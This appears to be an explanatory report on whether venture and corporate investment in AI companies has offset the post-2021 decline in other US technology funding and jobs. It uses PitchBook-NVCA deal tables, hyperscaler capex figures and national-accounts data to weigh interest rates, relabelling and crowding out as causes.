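# Does investment in AI companies offset the decline in other technology funding and hiring?

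## What "offset" means, and the background to the question

Technology companies fund their growth in two main ways. Young private companies raise venture capital by selling shares to investment funds and larger companies. Large established companies mostly spend what they earn, much of it on buildings, chips and servers. Since 2021, both kinds of funding have shifted heavily towards artificial intelligence (AI). Investors now put far less into young companies outside AI than they did in 2021, and many technology employers have reduced their workforces. Investors, economists and people who forecast AI's effect on work therefore want to know whether AI investment makes up for the lost funding and jobs.

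Funding totals suggest that AI investment has offset the decline in other technology funding. Investors put $515.8 billion into American startups in the first nine months of 2026, about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. AI companies received 82.7% of the money. Employment, however, has fallen. In April 2026 the American information sector, which includes software publishers, search engines and data centres but also phone companies and film studios, had 342,000 fewer jobs than at its peak in November 2022, a fall of 11%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm payroll employment edged up 115,000 in April 2026* (2026). The October count, in the bureau's *The Employment Situation*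 (2026), was lower again.

AI replacing workers is only one of several different possible explanations for that pair of facts. The first step in telling them apart is to look at how a startup turns investors' money into salaries.

### How startups raise money, and when they hire

Fewer than 0.5% of firms started in the US each year receive venture capital, but these firms make up nearly half of those that later go public, according to *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a research review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021). Most of the money comes from pension funds, university endowments and state investment funds, which hand it to a venture firm for about ten years. The venture firm buys stakes in startups during the first few years, then sells each stake when the startup goes public or another company buys it.

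A startup gets this money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first attempt at a product, a Series A for the first serious expansion, and later rounds for growth. Before each round, investors look at what the company did with the last one, and they can decline to invest more. Janeway and colleagues describe the rounds as a series of experiments, in which each payment buys the option to continue. Suppose a product needs $3 million to try out and another $15 million to build properly, and three in four attempts fail the trial. An investor who pays in stages spends an average of $6.75 million per attempt ($3 million every time, plus $15 million a quarter of the time), while one who pays everything at the start spends $18 million.

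Round sizes vary widely by stage. According to NVCA (2026), the average American seed round in 2025 was about $4 million, while the average round in the most mature group was more than $100 million. Analysts measure funding by deal value, the dollars invested over a period, and deal count, the number of rounds. A round of $100 million or more is called a megadeal, and a few megadeals can raise deal value while deal count stays flat.

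A startup usually spends more than it earns, so its last funding round limits how many people it can pay. Antonio Davila, George Foster and Mahendra Gupta studied the timing of funding and hiring using payroll data from 606 entities between January 1994 and May 2000. According to Stanford GSB's *VC Funding Signals Growth Strategy* (2002), they found that companies typically used early rounds to hire and to raise salaries to the market average. Getting an early round mattered more than its size. Size did matter in later rounds, and companies grew both before and after them, apparently because managers who were sure of the money did not wait for it.

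Hiring can rise quickly when funding rises, but it takes longer to fall when funding falls. A funding round typically lasts a startup 18 to 24 months, according to *Economic Time Bomb*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used this "runway" to predict startup layoffs in late 2023 and 2024. A company that raised money in December 2021 could keep its whole staff until the second half of 2023 without raising more. Similarly, in the dot-com bust, share prices started to plunge in March 2000, but information-sector employment began to fall about a year later and kept falling for about a decade, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a commentator's reading of the official figures.

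None of this proves that investment causes hiring, because strong demand for a product could both attract investors and lead a company to hire. To address this problem, Bai's *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (2026) examines changes in local venture funding that were plausibly unrelated to local demand, using records that link 39,000 American startups to more than 700,000 college-educated workers between 2003 and 2018. In an earlier summary of the work, Bai (2024) reported that such changes raised startup hiring but also turnover, as people who joined in a hot market were less likely to stay. Using American Census data, Ando, Dinlersoz and colleagues (2025) found in *Technifying Ventures* that venture backing goes to a small group of firms, which then add a lot of employees, so it matters which companies get the money.

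### Why the two pools do not add up

The second pool is corporate investment. The most relevant part here is capital expenditure, or capex, which is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and servers. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

Venture funding and capex measure different things, so adding them together gives a misleading total for "AI investment". In a venture round, a startup sells shares for cash, which it may then take two years to spend. Capex is the money a company spends on assets such as buildings and equipment.

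The bigger problem is double counting. Since cloud computing arrived in 2006, startups have been able to rent computing power in small amounts instead of buying machines. Janeway and colleagues explain that this made new companies much cheaper to start. AI companies rent on a vast scale, so the servers they use appear in the cloud company's accounts, while the money they raise to pay the rent appears in the venture statistics.

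Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory. The laboratory spends $2 billion on staff and $8 billion on renting servers from the same cloud company, which buys $8 billion of servers to meet the order. Venture statistics record $10 billion and capex statistics record $8 billion, for a total of $18 billion. But the two companies together have paid others only $10 billion, of which $8 billion went on servers and $2 billion on wages. NVCA estimates that about 30% of the money that went into American AI companies in 2025 involved a loop of this kind between hyperscalers and AI laboratories. On $222 billion of AI deals, that rough estimate comes to about $67 billion.

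### Three ways to offset a decline

"Offset" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about whether AI money has offset the decline are often using different ones.

Investment in AI companies offsets the decline in dollars if it returns total funding to its previous level. It offsets the decline in breadth if the number and range of companies that get funded recover as well. It offsets the decline in jobs if employment recovers, which economists can measure in job-years (one person employed for one year).

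An invented example shows how an offset in funding can differ from an offset in hiring. In a good year, 100 ordinary startups raise $10 million each. Each spends $7 million on pay at $200,000 per person, enough for 35 job-years. Then half of them lose their funding, and AI companies raise $600 million. In one version, a single AI laboratory raises all of it and spends $120 million on staff who cost $400,000 each and the rest on computing. In the other, 50 small AI startups raise $12 million each and spend $4 million of it on pay, at $200,000 per person.

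| | Good year | One AI laboratory | Fifty small AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,000m | $1,100m | $1,100m |
| Companies funded | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| Job-years on the companies' own payrolls | 3,500 | 2,050 | 2,750 |

Total funding is up by 10% in both versions. With the single laboratory, neither breadth nor jobs fully recover. With the small startups, breadth recovers completely when measured by the number of companies, but jobs still fall short by more than a fifth.

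That table leaves out jobs at suppliers, which could change the conclusion about employment. A company pays its suppliers whatever it does not pay its staff, and suppliers employ people. In the version with one laboratory, spending on suppliers rises from $300 million to $630 million. If every extra $228,000 or so supported one job-year, the missing 1,450 job-years would be replaced elsewhere in the economy. Whether spending on computing supports that many jobs is an empirical question. Even if it does, the new jobs may go to electricians and chip workers rather than to the software developers who lost theirs.

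The answer also depends on the baseline year and on what counts as AI. Recovering to the 2021 level is much harder than recovering to the 2019 level. Non-AI funding is total deal value minus the deals that a data provider labels as AI, so if a payroll-software company adds a chatbot and the provider relabels it, non-AI funding drops even though the company has lost no funding.

Matching totals also don't show what caused the decline. AI investment may add to the funding other companies would have had anyway, or it may take money they would otherwise have received, which economists call crowding out. If crowding out is large, AI investment has partly caused the decline that it appears to offset.

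### Cheap money, then ChatGPT

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, held its main interest rate near zero from December 2008 to December 2015, and had raised it only to about 2.4% by the end of 2018. Low rates favour investments that take many years to pay off, such as venture capital. At a rate of 1%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $91 today; at 5% it is worth about $61. Pension funds that earned very little on safe bonds also had a reason to seek riskier investments. Janeway and colleagues report that global venture investment rose from under $40 billion in 2009 to over $250 billion in 2019, and they credit other causes too, such as cheap cloud computing and looser rules on selling shares in private companies.

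When the pandemic began in March 2020, the Fed cut its rate to near zero again. Much of daily life moved online, investors put much more money into startups, and technology companies hired very fast through 2021. In March 2022 the Fed began to raise rates, and by the middle of 2023 its main rate was above 5%. Venture funding fell during 2022. On 30 November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investors began to move towards AI.

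The first interest rate rise came only eight months before ChatGPT, and their effects overlapped because layoffs lag funding. Startups that had raised money in 2021 were running out of it during 2023, just when their managers first had AI tools that could write passable code and answer customers. American tax law also changed. From 2022 companies had to spread their deductions for research costs, including software developers' pay, over several years, and Congress restored the immediate deduction only in 2025. Comparing technology hiring before and after November 2022 therefore combines the effects of all three changes.

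Much of the later evidence uses AI exposure, the share of tasks in an occupation, firm or industry that current AI could do or speed up, to help separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. A company faces the same interest rate whichever jobs it cuts, so if its more exposed jobs shrink faster, high rates are a less likely explanation. They are still a possible one, because a company short of cash does not cut every job equally. Exposure alone also does not determine whether AI reduces or increases employment. AI may take over tasks that people used to do, which economists call displacement, or lead to new work in other tasks and firms, which they call reinstatement.

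### Two readings of the same record

On one reading, AI money hides a slump in the rest of technology. PitchBook and NVCA write that the 2026 totals "mask a more uneven market", in which new venture firms struggle to raise funds. SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025) described the global venture market as "propped up" by AI. The strongest evidence for this reading is the small number of deals. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) counted 44% fewer megadeals in 2025 than in 2021, so funding recovered through fewer, much larger investments. Startup staffing also fits this reading. American technology startups now raise far more money per employee in their Series A rounds than they did in 2020, according to the workforce-data company Revelio Labs.

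Others see 2021 as the exception. They argue that cheap money inflated funding and hiring that year, that the decline afterwards was a return to normal, and that AI then revived a sector that would otherwise be dull. NVCA's yearbook supports this view, although NVCA also co-publishes the Monitor. It splits 2025 into an AI market of about $220 billion and "everything else", about $100 billion, and calls the latter a normal, healthy year. NVCA is a trade body, so it has some interest in describing the market as healthy. Consumer prices also rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so a funding total that matches 2019 in dollars buys noticeably less. Still, 2021 is a poor baseline for almost anything, and AI does seem to have helped the youngest companies. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* was more optimistic about early-stage funding than PitchBook had been at any time since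 2021, and gave AI as the reason. On jobs, Wolf Street argues that companies hired too many people in the pandemic and then corrected for it, and that AI became a factor only afterwards.

The unwinding of the 2021 boom explains the layoffs of 2023 better than those of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 the information sector had lost jobs for 16 months in a row. Technology employers announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, while announced cuts across all industries fell by 41%, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the monthly tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. By then, startups had long since spent the money they raised in 2021. Large companies don't depend on funding rounds, though, and may have taken longer to cut the people they hired. Some of the decline in information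 jobs may also reflect how jobs are classified, since Wolf Street notes that many information workers moved to workplaces that official statistics count under another industry, where they do much the same work.

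## Deal records: venture funding with and without AI companies

PitchBook compiles its US venture totals from individual deals, using press releases, regulatory filings and similar records. It counts outside investment in startups headquartered in the US, whether from venture firms, wealthy individuals or large corporations, and excludes rounds that consist only of loans. It also gives each company one or more industry labels, such as "AI and machine learning".

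The table subtracts AI-labelled companies' deals from total venture funding for each year since 2016, using PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026). The bottom row uses PitchBook and NVCA's later count, which runs to the end of September. The last column adjusts non-AI funding to 2025 prices using the US consumer price index. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | All venture funding | AI | Non-AI | AI share | Non-AI in 2025 prices |
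|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 12.3 | 71.4 | 14.7% | 96 |
| 2017 | 93.7 | 16.1 | 77.6 | 17.2% | 102 |
| 2018 | 149.7 | 29.9 | 119.8 | 20.0% | 154 |
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 118.0 | 24.5% | 149 |
| 2020 | 176.1 | 49.8 | 126.3 | 28.3% | 157 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 | 33.8% | 282 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 | 35.5% | 168 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 | 42.5% | 101 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 | 53.8% | 102 |
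| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 | 65.5% | 110 |
| 2026, January to September | 515.8 | 426.6 | 89.2 | 82.7% | |

Non-AI funding fell by 60% in the two years after 2021. It has risen slowly since, and at the pace of the first nine months of 2026 it would total about $119 billion for the year, half the 2021 figure. The 2025 total was 8% below the 2018 total in nominal dollars and 28% below it after adjusting for inflation, since prices rose by more than a quarter between those years. Also adjusted for inflation, startups outside AI raised slightly more in 2025 than in 2017.

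2018 is not an especially low baseline, because very large rounds first became common that year. According to NVCA, megadeals raised $3.6 billion in 2010, $26.7 billion in 2017 and $66.6 billion in 2018. Total venture funding changed little in the years before that jump. It was $87.6 billion in 2015, of which AI companies received $8.9 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q4 2025* (2026).

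In dollar terms, growth in AI funding did not fully offset the decline in other venture funding until 2026. Between 2021 and 2025, annual non-AI funding fell by $127 billion while AI funding rose by $88 billion, offsetting 69% of the drop. In the first nine months of 2026, AI companies raised $305 billion more than in all of 2021, over twice the drop in non-AI funding. Total venture funding was also roughly a fifth higher than in 2021 after inflation.

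AI's dominance of venture funding may not last in the same form. Its share was 86% in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month figures implies a share of about 69% in the third quarter, although the difference also includes earlier deals that PitchBook learned of late. Some of the biggest fundraisers are also moving to the stock market, and money raised there doesn't count as venture capital. SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion by listing in the second quarter, and by the end of June OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both filed confidentially to list their shares. Venture funding for AI could therefore fall sharply while AI companies raise as much as ever.

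### A few very large rounds

In 2025, megadeals made up 3.2% of venture rounds and 67% of the money raised, and ten companies raised 30% of the year's total. In the first half of 2026, megadeals' share of the money rose to 87.5%. Seven rounds of $1 billion or more in the second quarter totaled $87.2 billion, about 60% of what American startups raised that quarter. Anthropic alone accounted for $65 billion.

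PitchBook and NVCA's widely repeated statistic that half of 2025's deal value went into 0.05% of deals is probably a misprint. That share would be about eight rounds, which doesn't fit with NVCA's figure for the top ten companies or with PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025), which put the ten largest deals at 41.2% of the year's activity up to that point. A share of 0.5%, or roughly 80 rounds, would fit both.

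Venture funding is also concentrated in the Bay Area, where companies closed about a fifth of American rounds in the second quarter of 2026 but received 69% of the dollars.

### Rounds under $100 million

Most startups never raise $100 million in a single round, so the total raised in smaller rounds is a better indicator of the range of companies that can get funded. Subtracting NVCA's megadeal series from the annual totals leaves $83 billion in 2018, $89 billion in 2019 and $97 billion in 2020. The figure jumped to $152 billion in 2021, fell to about $92 billion by 2023 and was $105 billion in 2025. It was $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on pace to roughly match 2025. Apart from the boom of 2021 and 2022, smaller rounds have raised close to $100 billion a year since 2020. After inflation, the 2025 figure is almost the same as 2018's.

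AI companies received about $42 billion of the $105 billion that NVCA treats as a normal market separate from the AI boom. Smaller rounds for companies outside AI therefore totaled roughly $63 billion.

Smaller rounds outside AI shrank in real terms between 2019 and 2025, while the total for smaller rounds looked steady. PitchBook and NVCA do not separate AI from other companies by round size for earlier years, but a minimum for 2019 can be calculated. AI companies raised $38 billion that year in rounds of all sizes. Even if all of that came in smaller rounds, companies outside AI raised $51 billion of the $89 billion invested in smaller rounds, or about $64 billion in 2025 prices. The true figure was higher, because some of the AI money certainly came in megadeals.

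The decline is also uneven across industries. Life sciences, which covers drug and medical-device companies, raised $37.3 billion in 2025, against $27.2 billion in 2019 and $54.7 billion in 2021. Excluding it makes the non-AI figure more relevant to technology hiring. The remainder fell from about $183 billion in 2021 to about $73 billion in 2025, a drop of 60%, compared with 54% when life sciences is included. (These totals are slightly too low for both years, because AI companies that design drugs are counted in both categories and so subtracted twice.) Consumer companies did worst, falling from $31.6 billion to $8.9 billion. Energy had its best year in more than a decade, helped by demand for electricity from data centres.

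### How many companies get funded

Rounds are harder to count than dollars because PitchBook learns of many small deals months after they close. It adds an estimate of the missing deals to its recent totals, but its AI count includes only known deals. Dividing the AI count by the total for the first half of 2026 gives 34%, while the published share, which counts both on the same basis, is 43.2%. Subtracting the AI count from the total would also be wrong, because it would treat every missing deal as a non-AI deal.

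The published share for 2025 implies that companies outside AI closed about 9,300 rounds that year, down from about 14,500 in 2021, a year for which late reports have long since arrived. Over the same period, rounds closed by AI companies rose from about 5,200 to about 7,100. The additional AI rounds therefore offset only about a third of the decline in other rounds, half the rate at which AI funding offset the decline in other funding.

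The number of rounds looks better in 2026. PitchBook and NVCA estimate 9,646 rounds in the first half and 5,012 in the third quarter, which puts the year on pace to come close to 2021's 19,699. If AI's share of rounds held steady after June, growth in AI rounds since 2021 will have offset nearly all of the decline in other rounds. An estimated 5,674 companies raised venture capital for the first time in the first half, on pace for a record of more than 10,000 for the year. PitchBook and NVCA say that AI coding tools and ready-made AI models have made it cheaper to build a technology company, which could explain some of the increase in first-time financings.

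There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The published share implies that PitchBook had recorded only about 7,500 of the 9,646 rounds, so more than a fifth of the count is an estimate. The record total would also be about twice the roughly 4,900 first rounds in NVCA's industry breakdown for 2024. The number of investors taking part in first rounds fell from 8,715 in 2021 to 4,610 in 2025. Fewer investors could each be backing more companies, but they would have to back many more for first rounds to double in two years.

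Of the companies that raised their first venture round in 2025, 12.1% of those in AI and 6.9% of the others had raised another by the middle of 2026. Part of the gap may exist because AI companies spend their money faster and need to raise more sooner.

### Fewer funds, and much larger ones

The largest funds are raising a growing share of venture money, and this affects which startups will get funding in the next few years. The ten largest new funds raised 13% of the money that went into American venture funds in 2021 and 32.9% in 2025. Through September 2026, funds of at least $500 million collected 78.1% of the total and made up 6% of the funds that closed.

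Three firms (Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital) raised $34.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48.1% of all the money raised. New firms raised 460 first-time funds (a firm's first fund) in 2021, 146 in 2025 and only 81 in the first nine months of 2026. Small funds usually write small cheques, so their decline should hurt young companies more than large ones. Some very large funds also invest in tiny startups, but a $5 billion fund can't invest much of its money $3 million at a time.

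Large funds aren't the main source of the money going to AI companies, however. Venture funds raised $67 billion in 2025, by NVCA's count, while startups received $320 billion. Some of the difference was money that funds had raised earlier. NVCA estimates that at least $80 billion, and probably more than $100 billion, came from investors outside the venture industry, such as sovereign wealth funds, hedge funds and corporations. Deals that included these investors accounted for 83% of the money startups received that year.

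### What counts as an AI company

PitchBook applies its AI label broadly. The Q2 2026 report lists 15 of the most valuable private startups and gives 13 of them the AI label. Those 13 include Anthropic and OpenAI, but also the payment processor Stripe, the payroll and personnel software company Rippling, and Polymarket, where people bet on the outcome of events. These last three may well use AI heavily, but few people would say that Polymarket's investors were funding AI in the sense that Anthropic's were.

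Counting only the leading model developers and their main suppliers would put AI's share of funding at around a fifth, compared with PitchBook's 65.5%. The five companies that raised most in 2025 were OpenAI, CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks, which together took nearly $60 billion, or about 19% of the total. Both figures for AI's share could be right. For assessing AI's effect on hiring, the narrow figure measures how much money went to companies with unusually large computing bills, while the broad one measures how much went to companies that investors see as part of the AI boom.

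Labels also change after the fact. In January 2026, PitchBook and NVCA put AI funding in 2021 at $109.4 billion. Six months later, they put it at $121.2 billion. Total funding for 2021 had barely changed, which means about $12 billion had moved from the non-AI category to AI. The most likely reason is that PitchBook labels companies rather than deals, so when a software company starts selling an AI product, its earlier rounds also count as AI funding.

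If companies have relabeled themselves as AI companies, the comparison between 2021 and today is biased. Companies that raised money in 2021 and survived could later become AI companies, while those that failed in 2022 could not. The survivors also had a motive. NVCA cites 2017 research by Pontikes and Barnett, which found that a "hot market" label attracts more capital than the quality of the deals would justify. Non-AI funding in 2021 thus includes many companies that would now call themselves AI companies, and part of its decline since then comes from relabeling.

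Relabelling ordinary software companies as AI companies is very unlikely to account for the whole fall in non-AI funding. Young companies and ordinary software firms mostly raise less than $100 million at a time, and AI companies raised $42 billion in rounds of that size in 2025. If all of that money had gone to companies that would have counted as ordinary software in 2021, non-AI funding would have been about $152 billion, still 36% below 2021. This is a rough upper limit on the effect of relabelling, and relabelled companies that raise megadeals, such as Databricks, could push it higher.

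Companies often announce the full sum of a large round at once but receive the money in instalments, or tranches. Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that investors had already committed. The date a database records for a round can therefore be far from the date the company can spend the money, and one round this large can change a whole year's total.

Revisions affect the newest figures most. PitchBook and NVCA put the 2025 total at $339.4 billion in January 2026 and $319.2 billion in July, while J.P. Morgan's *Innovation Economy Update H1 2026* (2026), which also uses PitchBook data, gives $324 billion. NVCA's yearbook seems to have mixed two versions of the data. It subtracts $222 billion of AI funding, which is 65.4% of the January total, from a later total of $320 billion to get "roughly $100 billion" for non-AI companies. Using AI funding and totals from the same date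 gives $117 billion in January and $110 billion in July.

### The same quarter, counted worldwide

Global counts show the same pattern with a smaller AI share. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports, using figures from the data company Crunchbase, that startups worldwide raised $159 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies received $102 billion of that, or 64%, up from 50% a year earlier. The accounting firm KPMG put the total for the same quarter at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The two totals differ by about 7%, and differences in which companies are classified as AI companies could widen the gap between estimates of AI funding.

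Most of the gap between Crunchbase's 64% and the 82.7% for the US exists because the figures cover different periods. The US figure covers nine months, including the enormous rounds of the first half. For the third quarter alone, the US share was about 69%.

Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports that world venture funding in the first three quarters was $698.3 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Based on PitchBook's US funding total, US companies raised nearly three-quarters of that money. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the number of deals worldwide fell by 23%, which is hard to reconcile with the rising number of US deals. The global figure may leave out late-reported deals, which would exaggerate the fall, or rounds outside the US may have become much less common.

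Crunchbase's data show funding reaching more large companies than in early 2026, many of them new. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second, and companies founded since 2022 received half of all the money raised in the third quarter.

### Did AI take the money?

The timing counts against crowding out as the main explanation. Two-thirds of the fall in non-AI funding between 2021 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. AI funding fell too, by 42% between 2021 and 2023, so AI companies can't have been drawing money away from other startups in those years. Something reduced funding for both groups, and higher interest rates and the end of the 2021 boom are the obvious candidates.

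Companies that last raised money in 2021 still trade at a 59.1% discount when existing shareholders sell their shares privately, according to Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. Such a company can raise money only at a much lower valuation, which dilutes its founders and embarrasses its earlier investors, so many try not to raise at all. At the end of 2025, roughly 41% of American unicorns, private companies worth more than $1 billion, had last raised money in 2022 or earlier.

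Around three-quarters of the decline in non-AI funding could be a return to normal. In 2025 prices, annual non-AI funding fell by $172 billion between 2021 and 2025. A return to the 2018 to 2020 average of about $153 billion would account for all but about $43 billion of that fall. Higher rates, relabelling and crowding out would together have to account for the rest.

Crowding out is a more plausible explanation for this smaller gap. Non-AI funding has not returned to its earlier level, even though AI's success brought investors back to startups. Jason Calacanis, an early-stage investor, said in November 2025 that "the institutional investors have zero interest in non AI deals". PitchBook (2025) reported that dealmaking was flat or falling further in nearly every field outside AI.

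How much funding AI companies could have diverted from other startups depends on where the money came from. Smaller rounds depend heavily on venture funds, which raised $65 billion in 2019 and $75 billion in 2025, a slight fall after inflation. AI startups and other startups compete for that money, so funding one often leaves less for the other. AI companies' $42 billion share of smaller rounds is about the same size as the unexplained gap. This suggests that AI companies may have crowded out other startups, but some of them are software companies that have been relabeled as AI, and their funding didn't displace anyone else's.

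Megadeals are different because much of the money came from sovereign wealth funds, hedge funds and corporations. A sovereign wealth fund that puts $5 billion into an AI laboratory would not otherwise have divided it among 500 accounting software companies. AI investment of this kind seems to have taken little money away from other young companies.

Older startups are the exception. Crossover investors, who buy shares in both listed and private companies, used to fund many growing startups in their last rounds before a stock-market listing. In the first half of 2026 they took part in $325.1 billion of deals, more than double their total for all of 2025. But they joined fewer deals than in any year since 2019, and PitchBook and NVCA say this caution has hurt the wider group of growing companies. Corporations took part in only 21.1% of rounds, the lowest share in a decade, and many are keeping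 cash to cover their own AI costs. If that explains the low share, corporate spending on AI is drawing money away from startups without passing through the venture market.

AI can also reduce funding for other companies without that money going to AI companies. Investors may avoid a software company because they expect AI to copy its product. NVCA dates the trouble in subscription software to before ChatGPT, when growth was already slowing, but AI has since given investors another reason to stay away. A startup may also need less money because AI tools let a smaller team do the work. Lower funding means something different for jobs in each case, and a startup that raises less because it needs less might be thriving.

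### Evidence that would separate the causes

The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate three times between September and December 2025, and by mid-2026 the rate stood at 3.5% to 3.75%. Over the same period, non-AI funding rose modestly while AI funding rose sharply to record levels. If AI companies had severely crowded out other companies, non-AI funding should have fallen. Crowding out may still have kept the increase small.

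The non-AI companies that do get funded are getting good terms. The median non-AI company raising a Series A in the first half of 2026 was valued at $44 million before the new money, compared with $33 million for all companies in 2021. The median non-AI startup that raised again did so at 1.6 times its previous valuation, up from 1.4 times in 2025. If non-AI startups were short of money, investors should be able to buy into them cheaply. But these medians leave out every company that tried to raise money and failed, and crowding out would affect those companies most.

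A better test would compare startups that face the same interest rate but have different investors. For example, two payroll-software companies might both have raised a Series A in 2021, one from a firm that later moved heavily into AI and the other from a firm whose rules or expertise kept it out. If the first company struggled much more to raise its next round, that would be strong evidence of crowding out. If both struggled equally, interest rates and the aftereffects of the 2021 funding boom would be the better explanation. The test is imperfect because firms that moved into AI may already have been less committed to payroll software. A researcher could run it with PitchBook's records, which name the investors in many rounds.

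Life sciences allows a crude version of this comparison, because many of its investors are specialists who lack the expertise to judge an AI laboratory. Its funding in 2025 was about 9% higher than in 2019 after inflation, while the rest of non-AI funding was about 36% lower. Both faced the same interest rates, and biotech companies should be especially sensitive to them because they can take a decade to sell a product. This pattern points towards causes specific to technology, which could be crowding out, relabelling or the fear that AI will make a product obsolete.

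A downturn in AI funding would provide the strongest evidence on whether AI companies crowd out other startups. If investors lost faith in AI and non-AI funding rose as they moved their money elsewhere, crowding out would have been substantial. If both fell together, as they did in 2022 and 2023, the two depend mainly on the same supply of money and confidence, and AI would have been supporting the venture market rather than taking money from other companies.

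## Company and national accounts: corporate technology investment

The largest technology companies invest more in AI than venture investors do. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $725 billion on data-centre infrastructure in 2026, according to Digi.no's *Store jobbkutt i amerikanske tekselskaper til tross for KI-boom* (2026), citing a Financial Times analysis. American AI companies raised $426.6 billion of venture capital in the first nine months of the year, and they will spend part of it renting these data centres.

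### Capital spending since 2015

The table shows the four companies' combined purchases of property and equipment in billions of dollars, based on their annual reports. Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies | 23 | 69 | 125 | 150 | 140 | 217 | 357 | 725 |

Not all of this is AI spending. Amazon's capex rose from about $17 billion in 2019 to $61 billion in 2021, largely because it was building warehouses and a delivery network. Even at the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property by value, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a guide to public data by Federal Reserve economists. The four companies' combined capex fell in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out,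 because Amazon and Meta cut back, so the AI boom in capex dates from 2024.

The jump in 2026 is somewhat smaller than it looks. Companies' spending plans usually include equipment on long leases that accountants treat as purchases, while the figures for earlier years leave it out. Prices have also risen. Computers and related equipment got cheaper for decades, but in the third quarter of 2026 their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, according to the economist Dean Baker in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). On the other hand, hyperscalers increasingly rent whole data centres from other owners, so capex figures could increasingly understate the buildout, as Soto and colleagues point out.

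Forecasts of worldwide spending rose during 2026. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review from May, cited a Goldman Sachs model that put AI capex at about $765 billion for the year. By December the bank's estimate was more than $1 trillion, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two estimates may not cover the same companies or kinds of spending.

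### Technology investment in the national accounts

Large companies' accounts include what they build abroad and leave out smaller firms that buy their own servers. The US national accounts cover investment by every business in the country, but they have no category for AI. The closest category is information-processing equipment, which includes servers but also office laptops, photocopiers and medical instruments.

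The table shows investment in that category at current prices, from the series *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. The figures for its contribution to growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, come from FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026).

| Year | Investment, $bn | Share of GDP | Contribution to GDP growth, percentage points |
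|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 442 | 1.9% | 0.20 |
| 2022 | 478 | 1.8% | 0.12 |
| 2023 | 467 | 1.7% | −0.07 |
| 2024 | 501 | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 627 | 2.0% | 0.37 |

AI had little visible effect on these figures before 2025, when investment rose by 25%. Growth has been faster since. By the first quarter of 2026, investment in the category was almost 40% higher than at the end of 2024 after inflation, according to CEPR (2026), a Washington think tank. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that this investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, or about 8% in three months.

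Investment in software and research is a better guide to technology hiring than investment in equipment, because companies spend much of it on staff. The national accounts value software that a company writes for its own use at its production cost, which is mostly pay. Software investment is about as large as investment in information-processing equipment, and together they came to about 4% of GDP in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, software investment grew at an annual rate of 9.6% and research and development at 7.5%, both much more slowly than equipment.

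Even the research figure overstates spending on people. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that if OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud, the cost can count as research investment. Amazon's purchase of the servers also counts as investment, so the same machines can add to investment twice.

Data-centre buildings cost little compared with the machines inside them. Construction spending was about $41 billion a year in July 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), or a little over 0.1% of GDP. Kalyani and Li's San Francisco Fed study, *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), found that data-centre construction was only 1% of business investment. Adding information-processing equipment and software brought the share to a third, the highest since 1947.

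Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the AI part of this investment by extending the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer purchases as a share of GDP and attributing anything above it to AI. It then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment. The method is inaccurate if companies change their ordinary computer purchases. For example, it underestimates AI investment if offices put off replacing laptops to pay for AI subscriptions. Soto and colleagues expect such estimates to become less reliable as the years used for the trend get further in the past.

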